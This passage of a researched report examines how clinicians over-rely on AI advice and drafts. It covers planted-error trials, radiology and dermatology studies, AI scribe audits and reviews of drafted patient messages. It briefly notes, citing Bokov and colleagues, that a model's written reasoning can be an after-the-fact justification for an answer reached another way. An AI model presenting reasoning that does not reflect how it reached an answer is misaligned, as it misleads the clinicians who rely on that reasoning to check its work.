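A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't randomise how well the citations appeared to support the answers. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it persuasive may have read the passages more generously. Some questions may also have been hard in a way that produced both plausible citations and shaky first answers. The researchers asked physicians to judge support separately from correctness, and repeated this above every rating, but the instruction can't rule out either explanation.

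The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. It therefore shows that physicians who find a citation convincing rarely reject the answer it accompanies, but not that removing the citations would have kept physicians from getting those 15 answers wrong. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to test this, in which researchers would pair right and wrong answers with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, citations that contradict them, or no citations.

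### Do physicians trained in AI resist planted errors?

CORA was wrong about one time in eight, so the dermatology study had few cases of wrong advice to examine. Researchers can get more by planting errors themselves. Qazi and colleagues did this in a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They described the trial in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in the journal NEJM AI in 2026.

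All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

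According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points towards the main score for naming plausible diagnoses, for giving findings for and against each, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
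|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages probably include some physicians who never read the bad advice. The effect of reading a flawed recommendation may therefore be considerably larger than 14 points.

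The gap may overstate the harm, because the control group had good advice and no third group worked without a model. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, the planted errors did no net damage compared with having no model, and the whole gap reflects missed help. If they would have scored 85%, the good advice did not help, and the whole gap was harm. Their score would probably have fallen between the two, but the trial did not measure it.

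Qazi and colleagues describe the control group's advice as error-free, but in their registration they committed only to not introducing errors deliberately. ChatGPT-4o may have made a few errors in that advice. If so, the gap between the groups understates the effect of receiving wrong rather than correct advice.

Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped. These physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after twenty hours of instruction, but untrained physicians might have done much worse, or no worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases to test whether a behavioural nudge would help.

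### How many of the mistakes would have happened anyway?

A trial from before clinicians had language models to consult shows why it is useful to measure their performance without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two cases without AI, then six with predictions from image-reading models, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

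Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 with the biased one. The gap between good and bad advice was 14.2 points, close to Qazi and colleagues' adjusted figure. About four-fifths of that gap was a drop below unaided accuracy.

That split does not necessarily hold for the ChatGPT trial, however. The standard model in the 2023 study helped only slightly, so clinicians who got the biased predictions instead lost little good advice. When a model is much better than its users, more of the gap may come from losing its help.

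Jabbour and colleagues also gave about half of the clinicians image-based explanations of the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these sometimes showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Even with explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. This was 2.3 points less than without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

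*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a different kind of baseline, which shows how misleading a raw acceptance rate can be. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o analysed the conversation and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor did not see its output. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of the others.

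The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). This figure probably overstates how often doctors accepted wrong advice, because when the assistant's wrong suggestion was hidden from them, they still made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Doctors and models can make the same mistake independently because some diseases resemble others.

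Seeing the suggestion may have raised doctors' agreement with wrong suggestions by around 17 percentage points, but this is uncertain because the adjusted interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8. In the published counts, doctors matched a right suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when they could see it and 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore raised agreement by roughly the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so there is little sign in these small numbers that the doctors were telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

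On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant than without it. This would be expected if wrong advice mostly hurts doctors who would otherwise have been right. However, the researchers ranked the cases by how well unassisted doctors did on them, so good luck in the unassisted group would produce the same pattern. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

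The same caution applies to a larger experiment with radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without a model. The others received a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 points higher than the control group, while the other two groups did not clearly score higher than it.

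When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases with the single answer, 30% with step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% with the list of five diagnoses (counting the diagnosis at the top). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw a single answer repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning.

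GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format, missing five of the 20 with the single answer, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists might have made some of the list's extra errors without the advice. The participants recorded no first answer before seeing it, so the acceptance rates cannot distinguish errors caused by the advice from errors they would have made anyway.

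An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem, as the missed prescribing alerts did in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. He also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. These studies may partly measure how people respond to advice from any source.

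### Does experience protect?

Experience seems to help, but how much depends on the task. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. They believed an AI was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

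When the suggestion was correct, readers at all three experience levels rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so it is unclear how many they would have got wrong unaided.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, found much stronger protection. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast imaging reports, which two radiologists then checked and corrected. Each report came in two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a misleading one. Twenty radiology residents saw one version of each case and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

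| Residents | Right recommendation with a sensible estimate | Right recommendation with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4–5, after a breast imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers, where the misleading estimate made the risk look too low, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. They had probably relied on the AI when it was right, too. With a sensible estimate, they recommended the right next step for 92% of the cancers but assigned the right BI-RADS group to only 44%, which suggests that many took the recommendation from the AI without working out the case. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap in skill. If so, the 92% is a poor guide to what these residents would achieve alone, and the fall to 48% combines the harm from misleading advice with the loss of helpful advice, as in the ChatGPT trial.

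It is encouraging that the misleading estimates barely swayed the senior residents, but the task made them easier to resist. They differed from the sensible estimates by 33 to 80 percentage points. The findings were also already in words, so a resident who knew what they implied could see that the estimate contradicted them. The senior residents rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, and the junior residents at 3. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous mammogram would not see such a clear contradiction if a suggestion were one category off. There were only ten residents in each group, and the senior ones had both more years of training and the rotation, so the study cannot show which of these helped.

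In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, each reader assessed brain scans from the same 20 cases with and without AI, which provides the baseline that the two breast imaging studies lack. The AI sometimes marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

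Hospitals should be careful about leaving the checking to whichever junior doctor is free. But knowing the subject well enough to see that a suggestion is wrong may be more useful than seniority. Liu and colleagues valued ChatGPT's alert suggestions partly because the suggestions went beyond a single specialty, but a specialist reviewer will be least equipped to check suggestions of that kind.

### Why there is no single rate

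It is tempting to average these results into one acceptance rate. Sánchez declines to combine the studies of harm that he reviewed, because they examined different mechanisms with different designs, and the same applies here. Some researchers counted right answers that people gave up, some counted diagnoses that matched the model's, and others measured a fall in a score. The studies also differ in where the wrong advice came from and how much of it there was:

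| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Share of advice that was wrong | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | 12.5% | Same physician's first answer |
| Spitzer and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | 20% to 35%, depending on format | Separate group |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | 36% | Consultations with the advice hidden |
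| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers | 30% after the first ten cases | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | Researchers | 50% in the group given errors | None |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Researchers | 50% | None |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A biased model | 50% from the biased model | Two cases before any AI |

These experiments could overstate or understate how carefully clinicians check advice in practice. Clinicians who meet an error in every second case may grow suspicious and check more carefully than they would with a tool that errs once in fifty cases. But the cases are simulated, and clinicians may check more carefully when a real patient could be hurt. None of the studies shows which effect is larger.

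A researcher can plant an error that any trained physician ought to catch, but a model's own errors tend to occur in confusing cases, where the clinician is also more likely to be unsure. CORA was wrong in 20% of the cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, and in 9% of the cases where that answer was right.

Despite these differences, the studies show that clinicians follow some wrong advice and reject some right advice, even after specialist training or a course in AI. The groups that resisted wrong advice almost completely were very experienced or well-trained readers who could recognise the errors from the material in front of them. These findings do not support a plan that assumes reviewers will catch nearly every error.

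Chanda and colleagues' 35% is probably the best single figure for a hospital to start from, because it counts only clinicians who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. To estimate expected harm, the hospital also needs to know how often the model is wrong when the clinician would have been right. In the dermatology study, this happened in 48 of 736 decisions. Per 1,000 decisions, wrong advice turned about 23 right answers into wrong ones, while right advice corrected about 150 wrong answers. A more accurate model would reduce the number of right answers lost even if clinicians checked no better. These studies cannot show whether clinicians resist a newer model's remaining errors any better.

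RAIR and RSR can also be calculated only when the clinician has an answer before seeing the suggestion. A doctor who opens a drafted reply to a patient usually has not written her own, so researchers who study drafts have to plant errors in them and count how many the doctor removes.

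## Do clinicians catch errors in drafted messages and notes?

A clinician reviewing a draft can read it, find that it sounds right and approve it without working out what she would have written herself.

Omissions in a draft are harder to notice than false statements. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, attribute this to the difference between recognition and recall. A reviewer can recognise a wrong statement when she reads it, but to notice an omission she has to remember what the patient said, possibly after seeing several other patients.

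### Four flawed drafts in eighteen

The most direct test so far is a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Researchers from the hospital system MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

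- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- a generic answer about stomach viruses, when the child in question had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment

Biro and Ratwani, two of the researchers, report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that the physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors on average, and that only one physician caught all four. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis error.

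Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but sent it with the error still in it. These physicians had evidently read the draft closely enough to want to improve it.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. These ratings are partly understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no such error. The researchers suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less vigilant, but they did not test this by varying the share of flawed drafts. Hospitals often evaluate a new tool by asking the people who use it, and such an evaluation would have been very favourable here.

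The simulation had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch, so the two-thirds figure does not show how much harm the drafts added. The figure also gives a typing error the same weight as a missed emergency. Because it is an average over only four errors, it is a poor guide to how well physicians would catch other kinds of mistakes.

### Are omissions harder to catch?

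The argument about recall is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians in the message simulation caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, but this comparison is based on only four drafts. A physician replying to a message can also look at what the patient wrote, whereas the only source for a consultation note may be her memory or a recording she has no time to replay. Omissions could therefore still be harder to catch than objective errors when the draft is a note, even if they aren't when it is a message.

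Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested note review more directly. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they wrote notes for the same cases by editing drafts from a small language model running on the hospital's own computers.

The researchers found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This result is much better than the one in the message simulation, but it concerns a single error, and the physicians had written up the same case themselves shortly before, an advantage most reviewers don't have.

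The drafts also contained six omissions. Of the physicians' 36 handwritten notes for those cases, 21 left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the missing details were not very important. It could equally mean that people and models tend to forget the same things. In that case, review won't help much, because a physician who leaves something out of her own note is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft. The researchers did not report whether the physicians added the six items when editing.

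Reviewers restore some missing content. In a small experiment reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources and edited them. Editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, whether or not software had pointed out possible gaps. The researchers used GPT-5 to count the omissions, and they describe the results as preliminary.

Three other emergency physicians rated the Seoul notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written:

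| | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts scored better than the handwritten notes on all four measures, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. So the tool passes Friedman's test, which requires physicians to do better with it than without it (PM greater than P). It is less clear that the physicians added much to the drafts, since their editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and correct.

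That last result may not be real. The raters saw each unedited draft six times, and when Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the drafts and edited notes no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness. The raters also agreed poorly about what was correct. Still, the scores give no evidence that physicians who spent half a minute on a draft made it more accurate on average, even though nearly all of them caught the one invented detail.

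### What an unedited note shows

Physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe with real patients in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 volunteers used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They also scored each error from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent) for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

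Of the 356 drafts, 337 (94.7%) had no significant errors, defined as errors scored 4 or 5, and 68% had no quality concerns at all. Physicians found omissions in 18% of drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and things said during the visit but wrongly recorded in 9.3%. Among the 19 drafts with significant errors, one wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was never part of the plan.

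These figures include only the errors the physicians noticed. They rated notes of their own visits, usually about four hours later, so an omission wasn't counted if the physician had also forgotten the detail. But the survey asked specifically about omissions and hallucinations, which probably made the physicians check more carefully than usual.

The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. They may still have checked those 143 before signing. If about two-thirds of drafts have nothing wrong with them, even a careful physician will leave many unedited. Taylor and colleagues report the edits and the quality ratings separately, so readers can't tell whether the unedited notes were the good ones.

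Heavy editing does not show that a draft was bad, either. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing data. They may have liked their notes written a certain way. Across all the physicians, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and differences in taste and specialty could account for much of that variation. A change in one physician's editing over time may be more informative, and Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring for it.

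Many edits correct substantive errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined documentation from 200 encounters and found that clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They changed language style much less often (7.2%). But edits show only the errors that clinicians noticed. Finding the ones they missed requires comparing the signed note with the recording.

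Clinicians also give some parts of a note more attention than others. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, which states what the clinician thinks is wrong and what to do about it. Some use the scribe only for sections they think it drafts more reliably. This is a sensible way to use limited time if the serious errors are in the sections they check most closely.

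### What reviewers face

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes by running 142 consultations through them, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated encounters and scripts, so no real patients were involved. An AI model searched every note and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that remained were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

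The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another case, the note listed an ECG as done when the clinic still had to arrange it.

Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. During one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the scribe's note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

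The doctor who made the call knows enough to catch that mistake if she reads the section carefully. Later readers will probably take the examination as fact. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that other clinicians copy signed notes forward, summarise them in referrals and feed them to further AI tools, so a small error in one note can turn up in several others. They want researchers to keep tracking errors after the note is signed.

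Fox and colleagues audited drafts before anyone had reviewed them, so their results show what errors a reviewer would face but not how many she would catch. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might have supplied the names, sexes and dates that they sometimes invented. Without those errors, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but they used none of its products in the audit.

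Drafted messages can also be dangerous if nobody corrects them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 drafted answers to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too, so a fair comparison needs human notes of the same consultations. In the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), a team led by Ashok Reddy made this comparison using recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians each wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits.

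Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same encounters. The AI notes were unedited, while the physicians wrote theirs for the study, probably with more care than they could take between patients. The vendor has an interest in the result, but it suggests that a reviewer who replaces an AI draft with her own version won't necessarily remove every error.

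### How strict should the count be?

The 31.3% in the Fox audit depends heavily on how the researchers told the models to judge an error. They tested this by having the harsher of the two models review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, again under a different instruction.

The original instruction included the line "Your job is to REFUTE it if at all defensible", and the model had to reject any error it was unsure about. Under the new instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

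| Who judged the proposed errors | Errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreaker, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

When the same model reviewed the errors under a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, though nothing else had changed. The lenient review upheld every error the strict review had, plus 902 more. The share of notes judged to have a problem rose from about a quarter to almost all.

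The strict instruction covers only errors that nobody could reasonably defend, and the lenient one covers anything worth fixing, so neither gives the true error rate. Clinicians seem to be closer to the lenient standard. Two physicians, one of them an author, judged a sample of errors without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 32 of the 33 that the models had upheld, but also considered all 13 of the rejected ones genuine. Either the models had rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with an error flag when they are shown one. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. The second would itself be a form of over-reliance.

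A hospital should therefore compare two scribe vendors' error rates only if both used the same standard. The same applies to published studies. Omissions made up 83% and 54% of the errors in the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' audit. Part of the reason is that Fox and colleagues' models often rejected a possible omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Biro and colleagues relied on medical residents to spot the errors. When Fox and colleagues counted notes with at least one omission, as Taylor and colleagues had done, the rate was 15.4%, close to the 18% at Davis.

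The standard used also affects any estimate of how well clinicians catch errors. In the 115 notes, the strict panel upheld 1.2 errors per note and the lenient review 8.9. A clinician who fixed one error in every note would have caught most errors by the strict count and about one in nine by the lenient count. Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers decide what counts as an error before the review starts.

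Fox and colleagues mention another vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some clinicians may have seen the same passages and not thought them worth flagging, so the gap does not necessarily mean that they missed three-quarters of the flawed notes.

### The cost of editing

Careful review takes up time that drafts are mainly meant to save. Biro and Ratwani report that when MedStar's researchers tested two scribes on scripted visits, physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

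In July 2026 a team at Dartmouth presented a study of how much clinicians would have to change AI-drafted messages. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had models draft replies to patients' messages and compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written. A second model matched the two sentence by sentence. From the matches, the researchers calculated precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. They combined these into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

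F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average F1 of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the F1 score as a 26% reduction in editing. A reply written by a different clinician scored 0.24 on the same measure. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as Gemini's. A low-scoring draft may still be good, because the score measures how closely it matches one clinician's reply.

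Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* goes further, saying that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing. This may be true, but the researchers did not time anyone, and the hospital does not allow the models on live messages. The article also stresses that the study covered 146,000 conversations, but nearly all of these were training data, and Gemini's score comes from 100 partly synthetic messages.

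Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses in the article that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Gemini's precision of 0.20 implies that clinicians would delete about 80% of the draft if they insisted on the reply they would have written themselves, but they often don't. In Seoul, the edited notes overlapped more with the model's drafts (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the notes that the same physicians had written by hand (0.69). Accepting text they wouldn't have written saves clinicians time, but it also lets mistakes through.

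The Dartmouth study found that small models without special prompting or training rarely asked about symptoms, an omission a reviewer could easily miss. They did so in 2% of replies, compared with 36% for clinicians. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. When a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, the draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewing physician could add that question in a few seconds, but might not think of it when the draft already seems complete and reasonable.

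In practice, clinicians do not use most drafted messages. Hu and colleagues' review includes three pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts, though in one pilot the figure later rose to 35.8%. In that pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In the simulation, 35% to 45% of physicians sent flawed drafts unchanged, so the pilots suggest that fewer errors reach patients than the simulation implies. However, a clinician may ignore a draft because she dislikes its tone or never looks at it, so a low rate of use is not evidence of careful checking. It also does not measure how many errors were in the drafts that clinicians did send.

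The pilots have produced mixed results on whether drafts save time. In a randomised pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. Another pilot found no change in reading or writing time, although clinicians reported less exhaustion. A New York University study found that using a draft cut response time by about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The article adds that reviewing and editing drafts might cancel out the gain. If the saving is this small, an extra half-minute of checking per message would outweigh it.

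## Why are fluent errors hard to notice, and what helps reviewers catch them?

Researchers have offered several explanations for why reviewers miss errors in well-written suggestions. Some are based on experiments with language models. Others come from decades of research on cockpit aids, industrial control rooms and prescribing alerts, and may not apply in the same way to a tool that writes paragraphs.

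### Fluency

A language model's false sentences are as well written as its true ones, so good writing is a much weaker sign of knowledge when it comes from a model than when it comes from a doctor. A doctor who writes a clear, confident paragraph about a rare disease usually knows something about it.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this the "fluency trap". Sánchez considers the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong diagnosis in polished prose and in clumsy or hesitant prose, then compare how many accepted each version. The trials of planted errors instead compared fluent correct advice with fluent wrong advice.

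The closest evidence is a study by Ong and colleagues, described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A reviewer's sense that a case went smoothly is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right. However, the study can't show that fluent prose caused these effects, because a less fluent second opinion from a colleague might have had the same effect.

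Length alone does not seem to persuade people. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw its step-by-step answers, which averaged 189 words, or its single answers, which averaged 63.

### Persuasive explanations

An explanation can help reviewers spot a faulty step in the reasoning, but only if they read it critically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people mostly don't, because it takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the tool's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

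Researchers have tested this with language models, with conflicting results. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, despite containing nontrivial errors. The dermatology physicians also rarely rejected a wrong answer that a citation seemed to support.

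Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists because they could check it. Two of their results make it look at least as likely that radiologists trusted the reasoning without checking it. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 90.8% of cases if the step-by-step reasoning was sound and in 94.0% if it contained errors, so errors in the steps did not make them less likely to agree. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

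It is unclear whether part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps. Spitzer and colleagues point out that restricting the cases discards those where advice mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

Bokov and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can be a justification after the fact for an answer it reached in some other way. A reviewer will probably learn more by checking one step of that reasoning against the patient's chart than by asking whether the steps are consistent with each other.

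### The work of checking

Checking the chart takes time, and people may skip it when it takes too long. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of people using automated aids, six of them in health care. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnostic one in which the aid's output was hard to verify. Researchers had usually thought the bias arose only when people juggled several tasks. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, so the evidence was patchy. The search also ended in 2015, long before clinicians had language models.

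The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues supports only part of this explanation. The software logged when students opened the built-in drug reference, and they checked it less when they had CDS. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that students who used the reference spent 34% of their time in it without CDS, 18% when the CDS was correct and 27% when it was wrong. When the CDS was wrong, students who didn't open the relevant page made more errors.

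But difficulty doesn't seem to have been the reason. Asking students to prescribe eight medicines instead of three made no difference to automation bias errors. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them. They seem more likely to have stopped checking than to have been too overloaded to check. A longer list also may not be the kind of difficulty that matters, because each medicine takes the same simple lookup.

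In the study, 35% of students without CDS and 46% with faulty CDS missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the page that would have revealed the problem. So if a hospital's logs show that a clinician opened the chart before approving a draft, the clinician may still have missed an error in it.

Nobody has run the same experiment with a language model's drafts, but checking a draft thoroughly can be far more work than looking up a drug. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked 25 clinicians to judge whether statements in summaries of hospital stays agreed with the patients' records. With three clinicians judging each of the 13,290 statements, the work took 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that pace, checking one model-written summary in the paper, a single paragraph containing 30 statements, would take more than an hour.

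A doctor who had treated the patient would be much faster, and one look at the chart can be enough to check several statements, but few doctors will do this for every draft. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that automation bias is reportedly stronger under time pressure and when software encourages people to accept a suggestion by default, without giving a reason or checking it independently; a hospital can at least change the software.

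### When errors become rare

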